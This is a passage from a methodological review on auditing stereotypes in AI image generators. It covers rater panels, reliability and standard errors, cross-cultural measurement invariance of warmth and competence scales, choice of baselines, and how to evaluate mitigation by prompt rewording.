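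Kiden and colleagues suggest that gender or age may explain why some evaluators saw demeaning content and others did not, but these other explanations are weaker. The Nigerian woman who objected to a picture that two men accepted was also the only one of the three still living in Nigeria. In South Korea, the younger evaluator who objected to a face with "double eyelids" belonged to the research team, while the two 57-year-olds who saw no problem did not. With three people in a group, nearly any difference in background will coincide with the disagreement.

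### What communities notice

The team dropped its original plan for a benchmark with a fixed checklist after workshops in which participants often felt that a picture was "kind of off" but couldn't put the reason into a score. Kiden and colleagues also draw on research with South Asian participants by Qadri and colleagues, who argue that people keep contesting and renegotiating what counts as a good representation. Discussion added detail in the Pakistani group, whose members recognised the shalwar kameez, the national dress, but said that Gemini had drawn a theatrical version that nobody wears every day.

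Raters should give their individual ratings before any discussion. If they talk first, they may agree because one of them was persuasive, and the auditor would then have fewer independent opinions than raters.

Lan, An and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Far East*, gave users still more freedom. They asked 36 people from China, Japan and South Korea to draw "an attractive East Asian woman" with DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, using prompts of their own. The participants made 675 pictures and found 43.7% of them satisfactory. In interviews, they went through the pictures one by one and explained any bias they saw. The researchers sorted the complaints into 18 kinds and four patterns:

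| Pattern | Complaints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Westernisation | 144 | Heavy make-up, sharp cheekbones, broad smiles |
| Sexualisation and feminisation | 64 | Revealing clothes, flawless skin, only young women |
| Cultural symbols | 63 | Kimono in the park, Chinese dress on a Japanese woman |
| Racial stereotype | 13 | Slanted eyes |

An audit with outside raters would probably have missed much of this. Americans might not notice that the umbrella in a Korean scene is Japanese, or that a Korean is using chopsticks for a meal usually eaten with a spoon. Participants also made 14 complaints about broad, toothy smiles, which they saw as exaggerated and foreign, but raters elsewhere might give the same smiles high scores for friendliness on a warmth scale.

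Still, the numbers don't measure how often generators stereotype East Asian women. The participants knew the prompts, and the interviewers asked them to look for bias. The participants also compared the pictures with their own ideal of beauty, and a departure from that ideal isn't necessarily a stereotype. Some objected to tanned skin, and one complained that a face looked Thai. Such remarks may reflect prejudice within Asia as much as bias in the generator. The complaints also conflicted, since 22 were about eyes that looked too Western and 13 were about slanted eyes.

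People do not always judge their own group more kindly. In *Picturing Perceptions*, Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 283 American adults pairs of face photographs and asked which person was likely to earn more. White men overrated the earnings of white men, but Asian participants underrated those of Asians, who earn the most. Raters from the target group know its clothes and customs better than outsiders do, but they may share outsiders' stereotypes about it.

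### "Society" or "you"

The instructions can change the scores even when the raters and the items stay the same. Fiske and colleagues asked raters how American society views a group. Many later researchers asked raters for their personal opinions instead, and for a long time nobody tested whether the two approaches gave comparable results.

Kotzur, Veit and colleagues (2020) ran that test in three experiments with 301, 126 and 1,221 participants, reported in *Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not*. People gave more negative ratings when answering for society than for themselves, but only on a dimension where the group already had a poor reputation. For example, asking about society's view lowers the competence score of a group seen as warm but incompetent, but not its warmth score. In many cases the data did not meet the preconditions for the statistical comparison,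 so the result rests on fewer comparisons than planned.

This pattern could mislead an auditor who compares pictures with norms. Suppose survey respondents give a nation an average of 2.4 for competence when asked how society sees it, and 2.9 when asked for their own opinion (the numbers are invented). Raters then say how competent the people in the pictures look to them, and their average is also 2.9. The generator seems to soften the stereotype when compared with society's view, but it matches the respondents' own opinions exactly. The auditor can't correct for this by adding half a point everywhere, because the effect is limited to the low dimension.

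Kotzur and colleagues propose measuring a shared stereotype by averaging many people's own views. This method also suits pictures, because raters can say how friendly a person looks to them without guessing the person's nationality. Raters may hide opinions they are ashamed of, but blind raters have less to hide because they don't know which group they are judging.

A personal question won't entirely remove stereotypes from the answers. The students who made the faces for Hutchings and colleagues rated their feelings towards immigrants at about 79 on a scale from 0 to 99, but still produced immigrant faces that others found less trustworthy.

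### How many raters

People disagree a lot about whether a stranger looks sincere, so one person's ratings are a poor guide to the next person's. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters if a single rater has reliability r:

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

It is the same formula as the standardised version of Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of questionnaire items. For r = 0.2 and 20 raters, it gives 20 × 0.2 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4/4.8, or 0.83. Other panel sizes give these results:

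| Raters per picture | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

Three raters, the number used in ViSAGe and CuRe, may be enough to decide whether a picture contains a hat, because even a single rater can judge this reliably, but three are too few to rate sincerity. Each rater does not have to rate every picture, however. In the study of immigrant and citizen faces, 94 people each rated the competence of 100 of the 217 faces, so each face received about 43 ratings.

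A reliable score for each picture doesn't yet make a reliable score for a nation. The auditor wants a conclusion that would hold for other raters and for the next pictures from the same generator, and should therefore treat both as random samples. If every rater judges every picture, the standard error of a nation's average is:

SE = √(V(picture) / m + V(rater) / n + V(rest) / (m n))

Here m is the number of pictures and n the number of raters. V(picture) is how much pictures really differ, V(rater) is how much raters differ in general leniency, and V(rest) covers everything else, including one rater's dislike of one picture. Suppose the three variances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives a single-rater reliability of 0.2.

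| Raters | Pictures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.07 |

Using ten times as many pictures barely reduces the standard error, because the same 20 people rate them all and bring the same rating habits to each one. An auditor who treated the 1,000 ratings in the first row as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.03, about a quarter of the true value, and could easily report a difference between nations that doesn't exist.

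Having the same people rate both nations removes much of the problem, because a lenient rater then raises both averages equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A reaction specific to one nation still affects that difference, so the statistical model should let the difference vary from rater to rater. Hutchings and colleagues used a model of this kind, with random effects for raters and images.

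They also refused to merge the immigrant faces and the citizen faces into one average face per group, although this is common in their field. Merging hides how much the faces differ within each group and so produces too many false positives. An auditor who collects hundreds of ratings of one "typical" picture per nation makes the same mistake. Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the problem, because three almost identical pictures of a birthday party provide little more information than one. Kiden and colleagues noticed that Gemini returned suspiciously similar pictures when they repeated a prompt within a short time.

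### A reliable panel from the wrong place

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how well a panel's average ratings would agree with those of another panel from the same population. Twenty students in Chicago might reach a reliability of 0.83 for friendliness because they all respond to broad smiles. Twenty students in Seoul might also reach 0.83 but rank the pictures differently. Adding more students in Chicago would bring the reliability there closer to 1 without making the scores more valid for Koreans.

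High agreement can mean that a panel is too narrow. In Kiden and colleagues' study, the Irish and Pakistani groups had the highest average agreement, at 0.42 and 0.53, and both consisted of women of similar age. Dropping raters because they disagree with the majority will raise reliability, but it may also remove the only rater with a particular background, such as the one German-speaking Swiss person on a panel.

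Matching raters to the target group by nationality doesn't ensure that they represent it. Lan and colleagues' participants were 23 years old on average, all college-educated, and required to know English. Rege and colleagues asked their workers whether they identified with the culture of their country, but the survey was in English and reached only people who take paid surveys online. A rural Ugandan might have judged the thatched huts differently from the evaluators who found them insulting.

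Agreement figures need careful interpretation. Rege and colleagues report agreement of about 0.78 between workers who ranked four real photographs by similarity to a generated one. Two people ranking at random would average 0.5 on this measure, so 0.78 is weaker agreement than it may seem. It also doesn't measure whether the workers agreed about stereotypes.

### Averaging or reporting by group

Averaging ratings makes sense when the disagreement between raters is noise. If raters from one population differ in no consistent way, and rating the same picture again would change their own answers about as much as they differ from each other, the average is the best estimate of how that population sees the picture.

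Averaging the marks is the wrong choice when raters disagree because of something they know or have experienced. The three Swiss marks for the lederhosen average 3.3, which suggests a mediocre picture. A majority vote would be worse, because it would overrule the only person who recognised the mistake and approve the picture. In such cases the auditor should report the groups separately and give their reasons.

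The auditor needs enough raters in each group to see whether the groups differ from each other more than raters within a group do. Twenty German-speaking and twenty French-speaking Swiss raters would be enough to detect a large difference, but one German speaker and two French speakers would not. The auditor should also choose the groups before collecting the ratings, because splitting 40 people afterwards by age, gender, language, region and residence will probably turn up some difference by chance.

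An overall average also needs weights. If a panel rating pictures of Uganda has 30 Europeans and 10 Ugandans, European ratings make up three-quarters of the unweighted average just because Europeans were easier to recruit. The auditor should use only the European ratings for a claim about how Europeans would see the pictures, and only the Ugandan ratings for a claim about whether Ugandans find them demeaning. Objections from even a minority of Ugandans may matter. If three of ten find a picture insulting, its average is still close to "not demeaning", so the report should also give the share who objected.

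Kiden and colleagues recommend publishing the raters' backgrounds along with the results, which few earlier benchmarks have done. If the auditor releases each anonymous rating with the rater's background, other researchers can regroup the raters and check whether the conclusion depends on who the raters were.

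## Comparing scores across cultures and with a baseline

If Korean raters give a set of pictures 3.8 for warmth and German raters give them 4.3, the Germans may see more warmth in the pictures, or they may just give higher marks. The same problem arises when an auditor compares pictures with norms from another country. Even without this problem, a score is hard to interpret until the auditor has chosen a baseline.

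### Ten nations and two dimensions

The best-known evidence that the two dimensions apply across cultures is *Stereotype content model across cultures* (Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues, 2009), which surveyed 1,028 people, mostly students, in ten countries outside the United States. In seven European countries, 755 respondents rated how they thought EU citizens saw each of the 15 nations then in the European Union. Thirteen of the 15 scored clearly higher on one dimension than on the other, so mixed stereotypes are not unique to Americans.

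In Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, students rated groups from their own societies, such as civil servants, housewives and Filipino maids. In all three places they saw some groups as competent but cold and others as warm but less competent. High-status groups also seemed competent everywhere, with correlations from 0.63 in France to 0.87 in Spain and Hong Kong. Competitive groups tended to seem less warm, but this link was much weaker, with correlations from −0.48 in Belgium to −0.02 in France. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that their questions about competition suited European nations poorly. The reliability of those questions was only 0.40 in the Netherlands, one of three countries where the link almost disappeared.

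Western respondents usually rate some mainstream groups, such as students or the middle class, as both warm and competent, but none of the three East Asian samples had a cluster of such groups. Belgian students rated students 0.44 points above the average of other groups, while the difference in East Asia was between 0.02 and 0.18 points and not significant. So if Japanese raters give moderate scores to pictures of Japanese people, the reason may be modesty about their own group rather than the pictures.

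Societies also differ in how often they stereotype groups as high on one dimension and low on the other. Durante, Fiske and colleagues (2012) report in *Nations' Income Inequality Predicts Ambivalence in Stereotype Content* that this is more common where incomes are more unequal. The correlation between warmth and competence also varies. In *War or Peace*, Americans, Chinese and Japanese rated all three nations on the same six words, and the two scales correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 in the Chinese sample but only 0.24 to 0.33 in the Japanese one. A single favourability score that merged them would therefore mean something different in each country.

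These findings support asking about warmth and competence in many countries, but they do not show that a 4 in Seoul is equivalent to a 4 in Lisbon. If everyone in Portugal added half a point to every competence score, the correlation with status would stay the same, so researchers could not detect the shift from correlations like those of Cuddy and colleagues.

### One picture, two scores

Psychologists describe a rating on one item with a simple equation:

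score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the rater perceives, here the warmth of the person in the picture, on a scale where zero is average. The loading is how much the item's score changes with the trait. The intercept is the score people give when the trait is average, and the error is everything else that affects the score.

Suppose raters in countries A and B look at the same picture and perceive the same warmth, one unit above average. The loading is 0.8 in both countries, but the intercept is 3.0 in A and 3.5 in B. Ignoring error, the score is 3.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 in A and 3.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.3 in B. The gap of 0.5 comes entirely from the intercepts.

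Unequal loadings cause a different problem. If the loading is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, two pictures that differ by one unit of perceived warmth get scores 0.8 apart in A and 0.4 apart in B. People in B would appear to see half as large a difference as people in A, even though both groups perceived the same difference.

Measurement invariance means that these parts of the equation are the same in both populations. Researchers test it in steps, each stricter than the last:

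| Level | What has to be equal | What an auditor can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which dimension | No scores yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Gaps between nations, and links with other measures |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

The test compares items with each other, so it can miss a difference in marking that affects all of them equally. It can detect people in B adding half a point to "sincere" alone, but not adding half a point to all six warmth items. In the second case, the statistics cannot distinguish generous marking from greater perceived warmth. An auditor can check for general generosity by having both panels use the same five-point scale to rate something that has little to do with stereotypes, such as how sharp or bright the pictures are.

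### How the published scales did

For most of the model's history, researchers compared average scores without running these tests. In *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022) ran them on 107 published datasets with 31,673 English- or German-speaking participants. They first checked, for each rated group, whether the items formed one warmth dimension and one competence dimension, as in the theory, and then whether the groups in a dataset could be compared.

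| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Rated groups | 586 | 507 |
| Expected two dimensions | 204 (34.8%) | 178 (35.1%) |
| At least partial scalar invariance | 67 (11.4%) | 58 (11.4%) |

Only five of the 107 datasets passed the full scalar test for every group the original researchers had compared, yet the scales' average reliability was above 0.8 in both languages. Both results can hold because, if all twelve items mostly measure how much people like a group, each scale will be highly consistent even though the two scales measure the same dimension. A high Cronbach's alpha therefore doesn't show that the scales measure two dimensions, and their structure has to be tested separately.

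The 11% figure doesn't prove that nine in ten published comparisons are wrong. A group that failed the first check could not pass the later ones, and about a third of the groups with the expected structure reached at least partial scalar invariance. Many of the original samples were also small, which can make a sound scale fail. Still, few of the original researchers could have shown that their comparisons were right. Friehs and colleagues, who include some of their own earlier work among the problem cases, could not explain why the scales failed so often.

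Their tests mostly compared the rated groups, not the raters' countries. In an audit, scores may not be comparable across either one. Even if all the raters are German, the scores are comparable only if they use "confident" in the same way for pictures of Americans and pictures of Finns. If Americans seem confident to them however capable they look, that item will inflate the Americans' competence score.

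*Comparing Social Perceptions of Culturally Emic Protagonists Using the Stereotype Content Model* (Schemmerling, Friehs and colleagues, 2023) compared raters from eight countries. The 2,901 participants, mainly students, spoke English, German, Spanish or Portuguese. They rated their head of state, physicians and the movement against COVID measures on six warmth items and six competence items.

Across all eight countries, warmth reached at least partial metric invariance for all three targets. Competence did much worse, failing even the configural test in 25 of 57 analyses of various combinations of countries. All 25 failures concerned heads of state and physicians. The competence scale for the protest movement usually had only three items left, and a one-dimensional model with three items fits any data perfectly, so passing the configural test in those cases is not evidence of invariance.

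A shared language did not guarantee comparable scores. Portugal and Brazil failed the first test of comparability on warmth for two of the three targets. Brazil and Argentina, which speak different languages, reached the strictest level on both warmth and competence, allowing for a few deviating items.

These results are hard to apply directly to an audit. Schemmerling and colleagues ranked the items in each country by how strongly they loaded and matched them by rank, so the first item could be "capable" in one country and "efficient" in another. An auditor would normally run a different test, comparing each word with its own translation. The study's targets were also public figures and groups with very different records in each country, whereas two panels in an audit can look at the same pictures.

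### When invariance fails

The first remedy is to find the items responsible. Suppose raters in B give 0.6 points too much on "sincere" and use the other five warmth items as raters in A do. The average of the six is then 0.1 too high in B. The auditor can drop the word, or keep it and let its intercept differ between the countries, which is called partial invariance. The criterion for partial invariance in both reanalyses was that at least two items per dimension stayed equal everywhere. This is lenient because the comparison may then rest on two words. An auditor who keeps adjusting items until the model fits should confirm the result with new raters, because some adjustments will only fit chance patterns in the first sample.

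If only the intercepts differ, the auditor can compare gaps in place of averages. In this invented example, people in both countries perceive the same difference between Italian and German pictures:

| Raters | Italian pictures | German pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Country B | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

Judging by the averages, people in B seem to find everyone warmer, but subtracting one nation's score from the other's within each panel removes the intercept. The auditor can then report that both panels see the Italians as warmer than the Germans by the same amount, provided the loadings are equal across panels and the scale works the same way for Italian and German pictures within each panel.

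If the loadings differ too, the sizes of the gaps are not comparable, and the auditor should report only the order in which each panel ranks the nations. If the items do not form the same dimensions, the auditor should publish the results for each country separately, item by item, rather than under a shared label such as "competence".

To plan for these problems, Friehs and colleagues recommend larger samples and more than three items per dimension, so that the scale is still usable if one item has to be dropped. Auditors can also take items from *Universal Dimensions of Individuals' Perception* (2020), which used seven studies to select warmth and competence items that work consistently in a variety of settings. Those settings were mainly of interest to marketing researchers, so the items still need to be tested on pictures.

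### Norms from one country

Even an invariant scale can give different norms in different countries, because people's beliefs differ between countries. *Macro-Economic Inequality and National Stereotypes in 45 Non-Western Countries* (2026) surveyed 12,339 people about their own nation, Western Europeans as an economically advantaged group, and Western Africans as a disadvantaged one.

Participants rated Western Europeans as more competent but less warm than their own nation. They rated Western Africans as less competent and about equally warm. People favoured outsiders on competence and their own nation on warmth, and did both more strongly in poorer and more exploited countries. The competence result contradicts psychologists' long-held assumption, based mostly on research in Western countries, that people favour their own group.

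The European survey contains a milder version of this pattern. Portuguese and Spanish respondents rated their own nations at 4.00 for warmth and 3.20 for competence, while the British, Germans and Dutch rated theirs higher on competence. Economic position seems to shape how people see themselves as well as others, although a survey at one point in time can't prove that inequality causes the stereotypes.

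Norms from two countries may rank nations in the same order but differ in the distances between them. In a hypothetical example, generated pictures make Western Europeans look 0.8 points more competent than Kenyans, while the gap is 0.5 points in one country's norms and 0.9 in another's. The generator then exaggerates the first country's stereotype and slightly understates the second's. The claim that a generator "amplifies stereotypes" is therefore incomplete unless it names whose stereotypes were the baseline. Norms from the depicted country are useful but not a neutral baseline, since Kenyans may themselves believe that Europeans are more competent.

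The choice of country can affect which dimensions an auditor measures. Wang, Zhao and Zhu (2025), in *Empowering the Construction and Automated Measurement of Psychological Trait Dimensions*, asked 191 Chinese and 176 American participants to describe foreign nations in their own words. The researchers used a language model to extract the stereotypes, then grouped them into five dimensions with text mining and language models. The dimensions include cultural richness, development and progress, and social equality, and none of the five is simply warmth or competence.

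The other two have different names in the paper's Chinese and English abstracts. They are "power and influence" (权力影响) and "centralised management" (集中管理) in Chinese, but "dominance and threat" and "authoritarianism, and dictatorship" in English. An auditor who wrote questionnaire items from these labels would ask Chinese raters fairly neutral questions and English-speaking raters hostile ones, so a difference between the panels could come entirely from the translation.

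The dimensions are still helpful for pictures. A street scene can show development, and costumes or temples can suggest a rich culture, while a portrait reveals little about a system of government. But the participants described nations, not individual people. The American sample was also on average 16 years older than the Chinese one, so some differences between the samples may reflect age. Wang and colleagues also built a program that scores such descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of human experts on texts by 59 of the Americans. An auditor would have to check it again before using it to score Chinese descriptions.

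### What each baseline can support

An auditor can compare a nation's pictures with three kinds of baseline, and each supports a different claim:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from a prompt that names no group | Does naming the nation change the picture? | Difference |
| Population figures | Does the picture match how people there live and look? | Inaccuracy |
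| Survey norms | Does the picture match what people believe about the nation? | Reproduction or amplification of a stereotype |

Red umbrellas in every picture of a Dutch person would stand out against the first two baselines but match no survey norm.

Dehdashtian and colleagues made the first kind of comparison with Stable Diffusion 3. When they asked for a doctor, 78% of the pictures showed men. The share rose to 98% for an Indian doctor and 100% for an Iranian doctor. The comparison doesn't include the actual share of doctors in India and Iran who are men, so it can't show whether the pictures are inaccurate.

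A prompt that names no group is not a neutral baseline. Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion's default person resembles a European, so pictures of Germans may differ little from the baseline for that reason. Comparing each nation with the average of all the nations in the audit avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which nations the auditor included.

### Turbans, sombreros and population figures

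For the second baseline, Dehdashtian and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures per nationality with each of three generators and used CLIP to detect attributes in them. Their stereotype score is the amount by which an attribute's share of the pictures exceeds its real share. The table gives some of the percentages.

| Nationality and attribute | Real people | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
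|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, turban | 0.2 | 27.3 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| Iranian, beard | 34 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| Indian, turban | 2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mexican, moustache | 25 | 77.8 | 34.1 | 84.7 |
| Mexican, sombrero | 50 | 56.6 | 17.6 | 58.6 |

Stable Diffusion 3 clearly overrepresents turbans in its pictures of Iranians. With 2,000 pictures, sampling error is about two percentage points either way, and even if CLIP wrongly detected a turban in 10% of them, the generator's rate would still be far above the 0.2% baseline. An even split is a poor standard for such attributes because it would require an unbiased generator to put turbans on half of all Iranians.

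A model's stereotype score depends heavily on the share of the population assumed to have the attribute. Dehdashtian and colleagues assume that 50% of Mexicans wear sombreros, which is too high. They use the same figure for Mexicans' embroidered clothing and Indians' forehead marks, which suggests it is a placeholder. With 50% for sombreros, Stable Diffusion 3 gets a stereotype score of zero and FLUX.1 a score of 8.6. If the true share were 1%, the scores would be 16.6 and 57.6. These round figures also weaken the finding that scores are worse for nations with fewer internet users, which rests on only three countries.

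The score for beards also depends on how many men the generator draws. FLUX.1 drew men in 83.6% of its Iranian pictures and beards in 83.5%, so nearly every man had one. Subtracting the population figure of 34% gives a score of 49.5 points. If FLUX.1 had drawn men in only half the pictures and given them all beards, its score would have been 50 − 34, or 16. About two-thirds of the published score therefore comes from drawing too many men, and the rest from how the generator portrays them. The auditor should calculate the share of men who have beards, and check that the population figure also refers to men.

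### Beliefs about nations are not facts about them

No census measures how friendly or capable a nation's people are, so an auditor might use survey norms, which record people's beliefs, as a baseline instead. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) tested whether these beliefs are accurate in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*. They asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 pairs of opposites, such as anxious or calm. They then compared the answers with personality questionnaires that people in the same cultures had completed about themselves or someone they knew well.

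The average ratings of each culture were very reliable. Two individual raters agreed only weakly, with a typical correlation of 0.17, but each culture had about 81 raters. The Spearman-Brown formula therefore gives a reliability of 81 × 0.17 / (1 + 80 × 0.17), or 0.94, for the averages, which matches the typical value Terracciano and colleagues report.

Across the traits, the median correlation between people's beliefs about their nation and its personality as measured by questionnaires was 0.04. People also exaggerated the differences between cultures. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, they placed the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian for conscientiousness, while the largest measured difference between any two cultures, using ratings by acquaintances, was 8 points.

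The personality questionnaires are an imperfect standard because they raise the same problem of invariance. Terracciano and colleagues acknowledge that translation and habits of answering may have weakened the match. A Swiss person who calls a friend careless may be judging by Swiss standards, which would hide a real difference between countries. Still, self-descriptions and descriptions by others agreed across cultures on most traits, so the questionnaires seem to measure something real. The participants described only their own nations and a typical American, so the study doesn't test what Germans believe about Italians. But if people are this wrong about the nation they know best, an auditor has little reason to trust their beliefs about others.

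A developer therefore cannot defend pictures of efficient Germans and inefficient Italians by pointing out that surveys agree with them.

### Reproduction and amplification

The auditor can test for reproduction by correlating the nations' picture scores with their norms. This needs a fair number of nations, because with 15, as in the European survey, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.51 in either direction about one time in twenty. Unreliable scores also make a real match look weaker. If the norms have a reliability of 0.94 and the picture scores have a reliability of 0.60, even a perfect match would produce a correlation of only √(0.94 × 0.60), or about 0.75.

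A correlation cannot reveal amplification, because it ignores how large the differences are. For that, the auditor fits a line through the nations:

picture score = a + b × norm

A slope b of 1 means the pictures differ between groups as much as the beliefs do, and a larger slope means the pictures exaggerate those differences. In the European survey, Germany and the United Kingdom averaged 4.01 for competence, while Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain averaged 3.13, a gap of 0.88. Suppose generated pictures of the two groups average 3.9 and 3.5. The slope is then 0.4/0.88, or about 0.45, so the generator seems to shrink the gap by about half.

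That conclusion would be premature, because people may use less of the scale when they judge a stranger in a picture than when they judge a whole nation. The loading in the earlier equation would then be lower for pictures, and a generator that reproduced the stereotype in full could still give a slope of 0.45. A claim about amplification requires at least metric invariance between the two tasks, which is much harder to show than agreement in rank.

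The auditor can avoid the problem by having the same panel rate real photographs of people from the same nations, mixed in with the generated pictures. If the average ratings of two groups differ by 0.2 points for the photographs and 0.4 for the generated pictures, the generator doubles the difference. The photographs should come from people who recorded their own everyday lives. Press and stock photographs are easier to obtain, but photographers may have selected them for their clichés, which would make the generator seem to exaggerate less than it does.

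## Testing what mitigation changes

After an audit finds a stereotype and the developer tries to remove it, the auditor has to find out what the fix changed. Comparing a single score before and after is not enough, because an average can move even if the generator portrays every group exactly as it did before.

### Composition and portrayal in one average

Suppose an auditor asks for pictures of Dutch people. Raters place 90% of the people in group A and 10% in group B, which could be light-skinned and dark-skinned people. Group A averages 4.0 for competence and group B averages 3.2. The overall mean weights each group by its share:

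overall mean = 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 3.92

The developer then makes the generator draw both groups equally often, and the ratings stay the same:

overall mean = 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 3.60

The composition is now equal, but the gap of 0.8 in portrayal remains, and the unflattering portrayal of group B appears five times as often as before. An auditor who looked only at the overall mean would conclude that the fix had made people look less competent, and one who only counted faces would conclude that it had solved the problem. Weinmann and colleagues call unequal composition "representational" bias and stereotyped portrayal "presentational" bias.

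The table adds two other possible outcomes.

| | Share of group B | Mean of A | Mean of B | Gap | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 10% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.92 |
| Only composition changes | 50% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.60 |
| Only portrayal changes | 10% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Both change | 50% | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.70 |

When both change, the auditor can split the difference in the overall mean into two parts:

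composition part = change in A's share × average gap

portrayal part = A's average share × change in A's mean + B's average share × change in B's mean

"Average" here means halfway between the values before and after. For the last row, the composition part is −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24, and the portrayal part is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.02. The overall mean therefore fell by 0.22, even though the gap halved. A quarter of the reduction in the gap came from making group A look less competent, so the auditor should publish both groups' means as well as the gap.

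### Rewording the prompt

The easiest fix is to change the prompt. This works with any generator, including those that outsiders can't modify, but it can fix only what the generator changes in response to wording. It can also backfire. Urman and colleagues found that automatic prompt revision adds national clichés.

Friedrich and colleagues tested a mild form of rewording across 150 occupations, five generators and nine languages. They replaced job titles with descriptions, so that "an accountant" became a person who manages other people's finances. For each prompt, they measured how far the share of women was from 50%, then averaged the distances. The descriptions usually reduced the gender bias but left much of it in place.

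They also made the pictures match the occupation slightly less well and caused the generators to produce busy scenes without a recognisable face more often. The median number of attempts needed to get 100 faces rose from 109 to 122 for the generator MultiFusion and from 100 to 106 for the newer CogView4.

In German, Friedrich and colleagues also tried the gender star, a spelling such as "Jurist*in" that is meant to cover lawyers of any gender. It could turn a male-looking lawyer into a female-looking one but usually not the reverse, probably because the generator responds to the feminine ending and very little to the star. Explicit requests for women almost always produced them. The generators can therefore draw female firefighters but rarely do unless the user asks.

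A bias score alone can mislead, because a generator can score well when it doesn't understand the request. They found that in languages a generator had not learned, its gender bias was close to what chance would produce. The pictures were often almost random, and some prompts took thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces.

### Rewriting prompts about nationalities

*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger kind of rewording. It used 34 prompts about nationalities (taken from ViSAGe), 33 about occupations and 33 with adjectives such as "smart". DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core each produced four pictures per prompt, or 1,200 in total.

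The language model GPT-4o then answered a list of yes-or-no questions about the pictures. For nationalities, there were 12 questions, each asking whether the pictures reinforced a negative stereotype about, for example, clothing, food, skin tone or wealth. The Social Stereotype Index is the share of questions answered "yes":

SSI = number of stereotypes found / number of questions

GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts to avoid stereotypes, and the researchers generated and scored a second set of pictures.

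| Prompts | SSI before | SSI after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupations | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjectives | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

For nationalities, GPT-4o detected an average of about four out of 12 stereotypes before the rewriting and fewer than two after it. The score fell for all three generators.

These are large reductions, but GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and judged the results. If it classifies offices as free of stereotypes, it can put people in offices and then give the pictures a good score. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its answers and agreed with about 88% of them, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most answers are "no". For the rewritten nationality prompts, agreement was 86.6%, and a program that always answered "no" would have reached about 86% if the researchers found stereotypes about as rarely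 as GPT-4o did.

The questions also overlap. A picture of a farmer in traditional dress could count as a stereotype about clothing, profession and lifestyle, so removing the costume could lower the score on three questions. Barve and colleagues developed the questions from earlier research, 15 outputs that they examined together, and GPT-4o's own comments. Psychologists test whether the questions in a questionnaire measure a common trait, but Barve and colleagues did not.

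In one example, GPT-4o rewrote the prompt "a photo of a Bangladeshi person" to ask for someone "confident" and smartly dressed in a city. The original pictures often showed markets and rural settings, and the new ones showed skylines, social events and offices. "Confident" is a competence item in Fiske and colleagues' questionnaire, so the competence scale would not be a fair test of the new pictures.

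Barve and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting removed some cultural detail along with the stereotypes. They argue that some cues are harmless, such as a sushi chef's traditional dress. The new pictures also often showed several people instead of one, apparently to signal diversity. This complicates a before-and-after comparison, because the auditor must decide whether to rate each person or each picture.

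The main figure in the pictures often stayed the same after mitigation. The prompt "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now on a public stage, and "a dietitian" still produced only women. For "a felon", the index fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new pictures seemed less relevant to the prompt.

Barve and colleagues then interviewed 17 people in the United States, who first described what they expected to see for a prompt. The interviewees often found the stereotypical pictures closer to their expectations. One imagined a French person among narrow streets and balconies, perhaps near the Eiffel Tower. Another, an East Asian woman, was unsure what Bangladeshis look like and based her idea on Indian friends.

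In 153 direct comparisons, the interviewees preferred the new pictures 72 times and the original ones 66 times, and had no clear preference 15 times. Chance could easily explain that difference. A developer choosing between the two versions by user preference would have little reason to adopt the fix, even though the index fell by more than half.

### When the scene changes but the person does not

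*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) examined why changing the setting of an image may leave the person in it unchanged. Its prompts covered people from 92 occupations, shown in scenes related to their work, in unrelated scenes, or with no scene specified. Four generators, including FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, made 66,240 pictures, and a vision-language model labelled their contents.

Dancers were women in 98% to 100% of the pictures and carpenters were men in 97% to 100%, depending on the generator. These shares hardly changed with the scene. Bakers still wore aprons and welders still wore gloves at similar rates in unrelated scenes. The background and framing changed more. Rewording a prompt to move a person from a village to an office could therefore make the picture look less stereotypical without changing the person's gender or dress.

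The overall result depends on how one averages. Kolli and colleagues measured how strongly one label dominates with a score they call Bias Intensity:

intensity = 1 − H / log(number of possible labels)

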